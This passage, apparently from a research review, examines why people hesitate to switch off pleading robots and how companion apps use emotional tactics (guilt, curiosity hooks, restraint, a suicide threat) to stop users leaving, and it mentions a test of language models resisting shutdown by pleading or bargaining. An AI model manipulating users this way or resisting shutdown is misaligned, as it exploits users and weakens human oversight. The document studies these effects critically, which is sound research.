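Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited before trying to switch the robot off. They had expected the longest waits when the sociable robot objected, because participants would already have come to see it as having feelings. The longest waits came when the machinelike robot objected:

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
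| Machinelike robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

They think this happened because the outburst clashed with everything the machinelike robot had said before. People who had heard about the sociable robot's birthday were used to personal remarks, but those who had heard only instructions had to work out why a machine was suddenly expressing fear.

This pattern is uncertain. The averages exclude everyone who left the robot on, and they imply that only 14 people switched off the machinelike robot after it objected. Their waiting times varied so much that a few very slow people could have produced much of the gap. The researchers used a test that assumes a similar spread in every group. Allowing for the unequal spread gives a 95 per cent interval of about −1 to 17 seconds for the eight-second gap.

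People with strongly negative attitudes to robots or little enthusiasm for technology took about the same time to switch the robot off whatever it had said or done. The effects on waiting time came from participants who liked robots or gadgets, most of whom were taking technical degrees.

Participants liked the sociable robot better. Those who liked the robot more felt somewhat more stress after the decision, but they did not wait longer before switching it off. A likable persona may therefore make switching a robot off unpleasant without preventing it.

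Bartneck and colleagues treated a long wait before switching a robot off as a sign that the robot seemed alive. In the later experiment, people waited longest with the robot that seemed least like a person, apparently because its plea was unexpected. People can wait out of sympathy, confusion, curiosity or politeness, so whether they finally switch the robot off is better evidence of protectiveness.

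### Beliefs about minds

*Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (Spatola, 2019) studied whether people's beliefs about what a robot loses when it is off affect their decision to switch it off. The only detailed description available is second-hand, in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024). By that account, a person asked participants to switch off a robot while the robot protested. Participants with a dualist view, who saw the mind as separate from the body, had more negative attitudes to robots and switched the robot off more often. Those who saw the mind as a set of processes, which a machine might also run, switched it off less often.

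Őrsi and colleagues note that Spatola did not report simple counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. The beliefs also were not randomly assigned, so dualists might differ from other people in religion or familiarity with computers, and either could affect how they treat a robot.

Philosophers disagree about whether we may unplug an AI that claims to be conscious and begs to stay on. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that the answer depends on our metaphysical assumptions, and they favour unplugging it.

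Most people who spare a robot may not have worked out any such position. In a pilot study with 66 people, Thellman et al. (2026) found that participants were more inclined to deny that today's robots have real mental states than to deny that robots could have them in principle. Most kept their view after reflecting on it. If these beliefs are hard to shift, reminding users that a robot has no feelings may change few minds. Many users may not need the reminder, since a person can doubt that a robot feels anything and still be unwilling to switch it off while it pleads. Testing this would require asking people what they believe and observing whether the same people switch the robot off.

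### A plea against an instruction

Horstmann's participants had permission to switch the robot off, but they could leave it on without disobeying anyone. Őrsi and colleagues told 106 students in Hungary at the start that they must switch the robot off when they finished, so the robot's plea conflicted with a human instruction. The robot was again a Nao, and it spoke English, a foreign language for the participants. When each student was about to switch it off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

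The paper counts 35 students (33 per cent) as not switching the robot off, but overstates the result by describing them as complying with the robot's request. The figure counts anyone who told the experimenter, who was sitting behind a partition in the same room, that they did not want to switch it off or did not know what to do. A student who asked "Should I still do this?" therefore counted the same as one who refused. The experimenter reassured those who were unsure that switching it off was safe and would not harm the robot, and it was eventually switched off in every session.

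The share is close to the 30 per cent in Horstmann's experiment, but the two figures measure different things, because Horstmann counted people who made no attempt to switch the robot off, even with several minutes to do so. Őrsi's experiment also had no silent robot for comparison, so some of the 35 might have asked for guidance anyway. It is unlikely that many would have, since only one of the 42 people with a silent Nao in Horstmann's laboratory left it on.

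The researchers had also expected students to give in more often to a robot they had worked with as an equal. In one version, the robot and the student guided each other across a board of tiles. In another, only the student gave guidance. In a third, the student described a route to the robot and neither controlled the other. The robot was left on by 34, 29 and 36 per cent of students respectively, and these shares do not differ reliably.

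Supervising the robot did seem to affect how quickly students decided. Supervisors who switched the robot off did so faster than other students, but those who left it on took longer to decide. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that supervisors found it harder to accept that the robot could direct them. But they analysed this pattern after noticing it in a graph, and only ten supervisors left the robot on, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

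Attitudes and discomfort appeared to matter more than rank. A statistical model estimated how the odds of switching off changed with each extra point on three questionnaires. Overall, 71 students switched the robot off and 35 did not, which gives odds of about 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. For a student starting at those odds, the model implies the following:

| Change of one point | Odds multiplied by | Chance of switching off |
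|---|---|---|
| More negative attitude to robots | 1.67 | 77 per cent |
| More tension about the robot's plea | 0.69 | 58 per cent |
| Less comfort with the robot | 1 ÷ 1.43 | 59 per cent |

The tension questionnaire came close to measuring the outcome a second time. Two of its four statements were about being unsure whether to switch the robot off and struggling to decide between the robot and the experimenter. Students answered after the event, so anyone who had stopped to ask for help would naturally agree with those two. The result for attitudes is also fragile. A simple comparison found no reliable difference in negative attitudes between the two groups of students, and the researchers reached their final model by cutting down a larger one that did not fit the data.

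The link with low comfort is more interesting because people are usually thought to leave a robot on out of affection. Some students who left it on may instead have been uneasy. Őrsi and colleagues can't tell whether these students froze or chose to obey a machine that expressed fear. An unsettling plea might stop people for a while even if the machine isn't cute.

### Robots that "die" or "go to sleep"

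*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) used an industrial robot arm with seven joints that had no face, voice or name and made no pleas. Forty undergraduates each spent about two minutes sorting screws while the arm leaned over and appeared to follow their progress. A researcher then told them to press its power switch to prevent overheating.

For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do in such machines, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in before the motors stopped. In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described the movement in negative terms such as "dead" or "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw it fold up. Most of the others in that group said it was going to sleep or returning to its place.

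The way the arm shut down also changed what students thought of it. On five-point scales, they rated the folding arm, which "slept", as more lifelike (3.09 against 2.68) and more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05) than the collapsing arm, which "died". They also liked it more (3.84 against 3.49), although that difference is borderline. Controlled movement looks intelligent, and the folding arm made an extra controlled movement after the student had pressed the switch.

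Oberlender and Erel report that every student described the movement in human or lifelike terms, but some of the quoted descriptions support this less well. For example, "It gently returned to its place" could describe an ordinary machine. The difference between the groups is much harder to dismiss. Of the 20 students who saw the collapse, 18 wanted the shutdown redesigned, and several of them suggested a slow fold like the one the other group saw.

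One student said the collapsing arm "looked helpless", so a machine can give a vulnerability cue just by losing power, even if its makers didn't intend one. A company can easily prevent this by programming a robot to fold its arms before it stops. But every student had to press the switch and did so only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gentler shutdown makes people more willing to switch a robot off again. The folding arm also seemed more alive, which might make some people more reluctant.

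### Size, childlikeness, fear and surprise

Up to a third of students held back from switching off Nao, a child-sized robot, when it pleaded to stay on. The experiments don't show whether its childlike appearance was the reason, because none compared it with a robot that seemed adult, and several other explanations fit.

Small size alone does not stop people from switching a robot off. iCat was shorter than Nao and also begged, but every participant switched it off. The iCat participants had just received a direct order, whereas Horstmann's had a choice and Őrsi's had heard their instruction before the task. The difference in results between the two robots may therefore reflect these instructions as well as the robots.

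Fear is a better candidate, since it was the reason people gave most often. However, the plea in both Nao experiments was about darkness, and people associate fear of the dark with children, so it may have made the robot seem both frightened and young. A robot that said it was afraid of losing its data would express fear without sounding childlike.

A facial feature can signal both youth and vulnerability. Popular Science reports that the robot in Wieringa's shaking experiments sometimes enlarged its eyes to show sadness, which would also make it look more like an infant.

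Surprise probably explains some of the delay. Afterwards, about half of Őrsi's students mentioned having been surprised. Surprise is less likely to explain the decision to leave the robot on, because only one of the 14 people who did so in Horstmann's study gave it as a reason. People are not always good at explaining their own behaviour, though, and "I felt sorry for him" may be easier to write down than "I didn't know what to do".

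### A decisive experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers could give one plain robot two voices and descriptions, one suggesting a child of about six and the other an adult of about forty. Listeners would first have to confirm that they heard those ages. The robot would keep the same body and say the same things during the task. When participants reached for the switch, it would do one of four things:

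- **Silence.** It says nothing.
- **An unexpected remark.** It announces that its battery is at 71 per cent, which is surprising but asks for nothing.
- **A calm request.** It asks to stay on, without giving a reason or sounding afraid.
- **A frightened plea.** It asks to stay on because it is afraid of being off, with no mention of the dark.

The explanations predict different patterns:

| If people hold back because of | They should leave the robot on more often when |
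|---|---|
| Childlikeness | It has the child's voice, even if it stays silent |
| Surprise | It makes any unexpected remark, including the one about the battery |
| Respect for its wishes | It makes either request, calm or frightened |
| Fear | It makes the frightened plea, in either voice |

It is also possible that the child's voice has little effect unless the robot expresses fear. Repeating the experiment with a taller body would test the effect of size separately.

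Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of people leave the robot on when it has a frightened adult voice and 45 per cent when it has a frightened child's voice. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Two voices and four endings make eight groups, or 1,280 people, about 15 times as many as took part in Horstmann's experiment. Using a chatbot or a smart speaker would make a sample of that size affordable and remove body size from the comparison.

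### Chatbots

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people decide whether to switch off a chatbot. The closest is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), where a companion chatbot replied when people said goodbye. Its pleas kept them chatting longer, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). People can return to a chat after leaving it, so staying a little longer is weak evidence about whether they would switch a chatbot off.

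Researchers have also begun testing the chatbots themselves. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test of whether language models resist or accept being shut down or deleted when told it is about to happen. Resistance includes pleading, bargaining, asking for a backup, playing on the user's guilt and urging the user to argue against the shutdown. A model that helps with the handover or comforts the user counts as accepting.

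The robot experiments were narrow. Nao spoke one or two prepared sentences and then waited. A chatbot can answer each objection, refer to things the user has told it and ask for a compromise, such as a pause instead of deletion. Users who have shared months of conversation with a chatbot may find its pleas much harder to resist than a stock line about the dark, or they may find them manipulative and switch it off sooner. The robot experiments give no basis for predicting which will happen.

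Switching off a chatbot also means something different. Closing the window stops the conversation, but the same model keeps running for other users. Deleting a companion's memory or cancelling the account is closer to what Bartneck's participants thought they were doing. Researchers would have to tell participants exactly what would be lost, since people may treat a pause, a deletion and the retirement of a whole model differently.

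### Students, short meetings and no price

The average age of participants in these experiments was between 21 and 25, and most were students. None of Őrsi's students had interacted with a humanoid robot in person before. In ratings collected by Perugia and colleagues, older people wanted to care for robots more than younger people did, so they might be more reluctant to switch one off. Children might be too, but neither group took part in these experiments.

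The meetings lasted about two to ten minutes and ended with a single decision. If a robot pleaded every night for months, it would soon stop surprising its owner, who might start to ignore or resent it. The owner might also grow attached to it. Horstmann and colleagues suggest studying people in their own homes over longer periods, partly because their participants probably knew they were being watched and may have wanted to look kind.

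The main limitation is that these participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and nobody needed it to be off. Wieringa's participants at least accepted a boring task to spare theirs. A family whose care robot has started giving the wrong medicine reminders has a strong reason to switch it off, and the finding that 30 per cent of participants left a harmless Nao running doesn't show how many people would hesitate in that situation. Researchers could start by deducting a small amount, such as £2, from participants' pay if they leave the robot on, then increase the deduction to see how quickly the reluctance disappears.

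## Evidence from companion apps and AI toys

Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Users may talk to the same persona every day for a year, whereas people in the switching-off experiments had known their robot for about ten minutes at most. The company usually earns more the longer users stay. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of these products in only one set of experiments.

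### Replies to a goodbye

Those experiments appear in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In their preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they stopped, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking.

The team then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each, 1,200 in total. A language model played the user, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The model chatted with the companion for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the reply.

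Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4 per cent) contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. Including Flourish would lower the overall share to 31 per cent. Earlier versions of the paper contain different figures, and the closing discussion of the latest version still puts the share at "nearly half".

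The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai but do not report how old the characters seemed, so the audit can't show whether childlike characters plead more than adult ones.

The team tested the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

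| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Vulnerability cue? | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | No | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| User is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | Weak: sounds disappointed | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Chatbot is hurt or neglected | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Yes | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
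| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | No | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hook of curiosity | "I want to say one more thing" | No | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | No | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | No | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used two tactics. The chatbot seemed hurt in about a fifth of the manipulative replies, or after roughly 8 in every 100 goodbyes on the five apps.

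The widely repeated claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14x" is based only on message counts for the curiosity hook. The baseline was very low because a neutral farewell leaves users nothing to answer. The needy plea kept people longer than the neutral farewell, adding 26 seconds and less than one message on average, but it was narrowly the weakest of the five tactics on every measure.

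### Curiosity, guilt and politeness

Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people chatting. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, since some people stayed to complain. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

Someone who stays to hear "one more thing" wants to know what it is and need not feel anything for the chatbot, so the 14-fold figure is not evidence of protectiveness. A company that wanted longer chats would gain more from a persona that teases users than from one that acts hurt. A designer who removed only the displays of hurt would leave the most effective tactic in place.

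The needy plea was also riskier for the company. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to stop using the app. The average was 70 after the needy plea, 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the curiosity hook. People also felt more strongly that the company deserved to be sued after the plea than after the neutral farewell (31 against 17). Some Reddit users discussing the earlier experiment called the chatbot "clingy" and "whiny".

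The hook may work less well once people recognize it as manipulation. According to an April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they suspected manipulation.

Guilt may still keep users in a chat under other conditions. The researchers had expected it to need an established relationship, and participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. A follow-up experiment found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but it tested only the curiosity hook.

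People's replies also look kinder than their ratings suggest. The researchers read 50 conversations in which someone had answered the needy plea. The reply was polite in 54 per cent of them and hostile in 21 per cent. After several more pleas, one participant told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". The remark could reflect real concern for Jessie, or only the habit of politeness that Nass and colleagues found people had towards much simpler computers.

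### Feeling responsible for a companion

If people develop a sense of duty toward an AI, it should appear in long relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) distinguishes two motives that most studies of companions treat as one. Attachment leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, while caregiving leads them to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A companion that acts hurt when its user leaves can draw on both motives, because leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who seems to need help. De Freitas calls the pull of the second motive "caregiving-system capture".

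The distinction is useful, but the evidence for capture is thin. De Freitas cites the goodbye audit as direct evidence, although guilt explained none of the results in the experiments that followed it. Two predictions of his account seem to be untested. The first is that a chatbot's pleas should keep people longer if researchers first make them more attached to it, for instance through repeated chats. The second is that users who feel responsible for a companion should withdraw more from other people, even after allowing for how much comfort they get from it. He expects adolescents and older people who have lost relatives or pets to be especially susceptible.

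Users' accounts show at least that some feel a sense of duty toward their chatbots. In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues described Replika users who felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker found similar feelings when they interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could often read what the companion had written instead of relying on participants' memories.

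Two users who had come to their AI companions for company ended up reassuring them. One woman said her companion repeatedly asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and would not believe her even though she "kept swearing" that she did. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

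When another woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it made a stronger plea by threatening to kill itself. She told the interviewers that the threat frightened her, although she knew the companion was "not a real person", and that she was now scared to try another AI relationship. Her relationship with the companion had ended by the time of the interview. Like the ratings of the needy goodbye, her account suggests that a severe enough vulnerability cue can drive someone away.

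These companions were playing romantic partners, not children, so their influence on users can't have depended on a childlike persona, which agrees with the robot experiments on vulnerability. Responsibility for the pleas is less clear. Another user had based the possessive companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so its threat may have come from that description rather than a decision by the company.

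*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, reports that users sometimes felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence or offline relationships, even though they knew it was artificial. This finding may differ from the goodbye experiment's because the relationships differed in length. It may also differ because the experiment included everyone who chatted with Jessie, whereas users' accounts come from people who had a feeling worth describing.

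### Grief, protest and rescue

Many users grieve when a company changes or shuts down their AI companion, and people often cite this grief as evidence that users care for chatbots. The grief shows protectiveness if users worry about what is happening to the companion, but not if they only miss the support it gave them.

Most of the measurements concern the first kind of feeling. De Freitas summarises a 2026 study in which he and colleagues asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Users expected to mourn a beloved pet most, followed by their companion, which they expected to mourn more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests they were not thinking only of losing a good product. In the same study, users who described a chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to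 write about poor mental health after an update changed it. None of these measures distinguishes missing a companion from worrying about it.

Some people mourn a persona that looked after them. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, quote a married man who role-played as a prince with a female knight "who was always protecting me". He deleted the app because he was thinking about that world constantly, and afterwards felt empty, even though he knew she was "just lines of code". His grief is strong evidence of attachment, but in the role-play she protected him.

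The largest public protest over a retired model was similarly mixed. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Many objected under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Most posts, 59 per cent, fitted none of the study's ten categories.

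Those categories cover what the model gave its users, such as companionship, relief from loneliness and a feeling that someone understood them. None covers a wish to protect the model, so the study can't be used to estimate how common that wish was. The plea in the paper's title sounds protective because it uses the word "kill". But another user, mourning a chatbot named Hugh, wished for "a chance to say goodbye", and others wrote that the model had calmed them or helped them through depression.

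When users spoke of rights, they mostly meant their own. Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 against 15 per cent), and one user claimed a basic right to "pick who I talk to". This makes #Keep4o weak evidence of protectiveness but still important evidence about control. Attachment, dependence at work and anger at the company were apparently enough for users to help reverse the withdrawal of a model that had not begged for its life or presented itself as a child.

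Better evidence of protectiveness comes from users who try to rescue a companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read roughly 800 posts in five Reddit communities about the end of AI relationships, and found that many users think of the companion as separate from the company's software. When a safety update changes how it talks, these users may conclude that the "real" companion is intact but trapped, and try to restore it. One wrote of watching "as they tear my companion apart piece by piece". Another wanted to upgrade the memory of an "AI bestie" who seemed to the user to want this "for her own sake—not just mine".

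That last remark is a very clear statement of protectiveness. Other attempts to rescue a companion may be less selfless. One user kept loading saved conversations into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. This person may have been trying to save her or to get her back, and we can't tell which from a forum post. The motives of users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) who felt obliged to safeguard a partner's "memories" are similarly unclear. The study treats this as caregiving, but users also lose something themselves when a partner forgets everything.

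Evidence of protectiveness is stronger when someone makes a personal sacrifice to protect a system. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became concerned about the company's LaMDA chatbot after it reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. He looked for a lawyer to represent it, made confidential information public and lost his job. The case also includes an age cue, since Lemoine told the *Washington Post* in 2022 that he would have taken the program for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. A single case cannot show whether he acted because LaMDA seemed like a child, because it expressed fear or because of his own convictions.

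*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* uses the case to introduce the "empathic shutdown problem", which is whether people who feel for an AI system would be willing to turn it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. Engineers have long asked a different question, whether the system would let people turn it off. The worry is reasonable, but neither Lemoine nor the students who spared a pleading robot believed the system they were dealing with was dangerous.

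### Classifying manipulative designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to sort the behaviours that keep people with a companion, and a needy persona has a place in each.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Where a persona that seems hurt belongs |
|---|---|---|
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | What the chatbot replies when a user leaves | "Emotional neglect", one of six tactics |
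| Chen and Hiniker | What the behaviour does to the relationship | "Soliciting care", a way of fostering co-dependency |
| De Freitas | Whether users seek comfort or give it | Caregiving |
| *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* | Traits of the companion, with their causes and harms | "Propensity to engender protectiveness" |

Chen and Hiniker give the broadest account of how companies can use relationships to sell. They define "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, benefiting the product at the user's expense. Their examples include soliciting care, rushing into romance, claiming to be real, asking endless follow-up questions and producing unwanted sexual content. Interviews can show that users encountered these behaviours, but not that a company planned them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that several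 causes may act together, including training that rewards engagement, fiction about jealous lovers in the training data, and users who choose insecure characters because they like them.

The schemes disagree about borderline cases such as restraint, as when a character grabs the user's wrist. De Freitas lists restraint among the features that exploit caregiving, but a character that physically stops someone from leaving seems powerful, not in need of care. In the goodbye experiment, restraint drew the most hostile replies. It also produced more extra messages than the plea did, so counting it as a vulnerability cue would make such cues look more effective than they are.

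None of the four sorts designs by apparent age, so a childlike companion that never complains, pleads or mentions its feelings would go unnoticed. Yet research on babyfaced adults suggests that its looks alone could make it seem more honest.

### Toys and robot pets

Some products appeal to people mainly because they seem to need care. Owners feed virtual pets and stroke robot animals in response to this apparent need, and few people would call this appeal a trick. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* generally advises designers to avoid expressions of vulnerability, fear or suffering, but makes an exception for an AI pet whose benefits depend on users caring for it and clearly outweigh the harms. Caring for a virtual pet can also bring people together, as in the app Pengu, where two people look after the same pet.

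The robot seal PARO has been tested more than most products of this kind. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some received PARO, some the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and some only their usual care. Residents with the working seal looked at it more and talked more than those with the disabled one. Both seals had the same large eyes and soft fur, so the difference must come from the working seal's movements and responses. The trial measured attention and mood, but not whether residents felt responsible for the seal or would have minded losing it.

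Talking toys raise a harder problem because a toy can seem both young and needy, and its user is a child. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested toys with built-in chatbots and found that some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. This is the same kind of behaviour as the needy goodbye, but in a product for much younger users. The testers were adults checking what the toys would say, so the test does not show whether children stay longer, feel guilty or take no notice.

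The closest evidence on children's reactions is the experiment in which several children scolded the talking doll My Friend Cayla, but that doll never asked them to stay. Adults' irritation when a companion app pleads with them not to leave is a poor guide to how children would react, since a six-year-old may not recognise the plea as a sales tactic.

Evidence on elderly personas is even scarcer. Companies sell robots for older people, but those robots don't necessarily seem old themselves. No published test appears to compare how users treat childlike, adult and elderly characters on a companion app.

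### Chosen personas and self-selected posters

Even a very large study of companion apps would have trouble filling that gap, because users choose their personas. On Character.AI they also write them, and by 2025 they had created 18 million characters. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22,374 discussions from the app's Reddit community, describes users as both performers and directors, who play a part and also shape the character opposite them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* mentions a character on the app called "possessive boyfriend". Someone who picks a jealous or helpless character may already enjoy reassuring people. If users of such characters were more protective, it would be unclear whether the persona had made them so or they had chosen it because they were already protective.

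Users' choices also affect which personas researchers end up studying. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research by De Freitas described in the Harvard Gazette. Findings from Replika are therefore much more informative about romantic partners than about characters that resemble a grandchild or a grandmother.

The people who write about companions are unusual too. Ten accounts wrote 28 per cent of the #Keep4o posts, and one of the 381 accounts posted 79 times. Chen and Hiniker found their participants through online communities and by contacting people who had already posted about their relationships. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study of Reddit communities, a language model flagged about 72,500 posts on Character.AI's forum as possibly about the end of a relationship with a chatbot. The app has about 20 million monthly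 users, so even if a different person had written each post, the writers would be fewer than 4 in every 1,000 users. The posts show that these feelings occur and how people describe them, but the feelings could be much more or less common among ordinary users.

The most basic gap in this evidence is that researchers usually record the user's age and the name of the app, but not how old the companion seems. A persona's apparent age may also change during a relationship if the user gives it a new picture or voice, or starts talking to it differently. As a first step, researchers could have people rate the age of public characters from their pictures and descriptions, then repeat the audit of how companions respond to goodbyes to see whether childlike characters plead more often. To learn whether users find those characters harder to leave, researchers would need usage records from the companies.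 Even with those records, they could not tell whether a childlike persona kept users from leaving or whether the people who chose it already preferred that kind of companion.

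## Arguments for and against restricting these cues

The case for restricting cues that draw on caregiving runs as follows:

1. Cues of youth or need make people want to look after a machine.
2. The response is largely automatic, so users can't easily choose not to have it.
3. The machine has no need that their care meets.
4. Users or other people pay for that care with time, money or personal data, or by leaving a system running that should be off.
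5. Developers should therefore not use these cues.

The first four steps are claims of fact, and the fifth doesn't follow from them alone. People also pay to watch sad films that make them cry automatically over characters who need nothing, and hardly anyone wants directors to stop making such films. The argument therefore also depends on whether users get something in return and would accept the exchange if they understood it.

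The first step in the argument for restriction, that these cues make people more protective, has the best support. People report a stronger wish to care for cuter robots, and some people spare a robot that pleads or cries. But most of the behavioural evidence concerns vulnerability cues, so a rule against childlike looks would have less evidence behind it.

### Machines that ask for care

The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle thinks people become attached to machines by looking after them. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a popular 1997 toy with a virtual creature on a tiny screen. The creature grew from child to adult if its owner fed, cleaned, nursed and amused it, and died otherwise. A screen that small leaves little room for large eyes and round cheeks, so the constant care the creature needed probably mattered more than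 its looks. Looks can matter too. *Diary* (Turkle, 2006) quotes a 74-year-old Japanese woman who looked into the large brown eyes of a robot koala and "swore to protect and care for the little animal".

Turkle's work also bears on whether the response is automatic. In 2001, she and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT whose arm was broken. The children tried to make it comfortable and wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how the robot worked, including the instructions scrolling on a computer screen. Within minutes, the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention.

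This suggests that explaining a machine doesn't stop people from responding to it. However, the children may have been knowingly playing a game, and learning how a robot tracks faces doesn't teach them that its arm doesn't hurt. They also gave up only some playtime for Cog.

The researcher Cherie Lacey goes further in Victoria University of Wellington's *Emotional intelligence comes at a cost* (2017), comparing the pleasure of cuteness to the "hit" from gambling or drugs and writing that it "makes a detour around rational thought". The experiments on switching robots off don't support this. About 70 per cent of the people who heard a small robot say it was scared switched it off anyway, so even if sympathy arises automatically, it doesn't determine what people do.

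Restricting these cues would help most where people have little chance to reconsider. An adult who takes a week to decide on a purchase can get past a moment of sympathy, but a six-year-old, a confused patient, or someone who hears a plea while trying to cancel a subscription may not.

### Cuteness as manipulation

Lacey and Caudwell studied several home robots, including Jibo and Kuri, and noticed that each lacked limbs, speech or the ability to move. In The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming*, they argue that designers "enfeebled" these robots on purpose, because films have taught people to fear powerful machines and a robot that needs help puts its owner in charge. The owner then feels warmly towards it and worries less about what its cameras and microphones collect.

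This account explains how a robot can seem to be under its owner's control when it isn't. The legal scholar Ryan Calo makes the same point in an article summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), warning that "someone else designed and controls" any technology in the home. Perugia and colleagues note in their summary of this research that big eyes often hide cameras, so even the face can help conceal who is in control.

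The claim about designers' intentions is less convincing. Lacey and Caudwell write that engineers could have built a robot that does everything, but no company sold one in 2017. A robot without arms is also cheaper and less likely to knock over a child. They did not measure what owners revealed to these robots. They also point out that cute products lose their appeal quickly. If so, the danger to privacy is greatest in the first few days, when the owner accepts the terms of service and connects the robot to the home network.

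Attachment to a robot can cost its owner more money over time. In *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future*, a book extract on Literary Hub, MIT robot ethicist Kate Darling discusses Sony's robot dog AIBO. The dog cost $2,899.99 and relied partly on Sony's servers, with a subscription that was free for the first three years. Darling asks whether the later price would reflect the cost of the servers or what a family would pay to keep the dog "alive". Charging for servers is fair, but a company that charges for the family's attachment exploits their care. Darling also describes a scene that legal scholar Woody Hartzog imagined, in which a family's vacuum cleaner looks up with big, sad eyes and asks for a software upgrade.

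In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues report chats in which chatbot companions asked users to do chores to earn money for them. One user's companion kept saying things like "Don't abandon me". The user sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed a button to generate a different reply, then felt bad about ignoring what it had said.

The emotional harm to that user is clear, but the financial cost of such pleas is less certain. One user described having to pay after running out of free messages during arguments the chatbot had started. Hiniker and colleagues describe ways a company could profit from pleas for care, such as selling virtual gifts for the chatbot, but they don't show how often users pay.

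These cues may also burden people other than the user. Parents looked after Tamagotchis during school hours, and Turkle recalls the toys beeping in business meetings. In *The Prevalence and Potential Problem of Cuteness in Zoomorphic Robots*, Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2025) compared the infant features of robot dogs with those of dog breeds. They raise the possibility of harm to real animals and want designers of animal-like robots to consider animals' welfare. For instance, a fashion for flat-faced robot dogs could make people keener on breeds that struggle to breathe.

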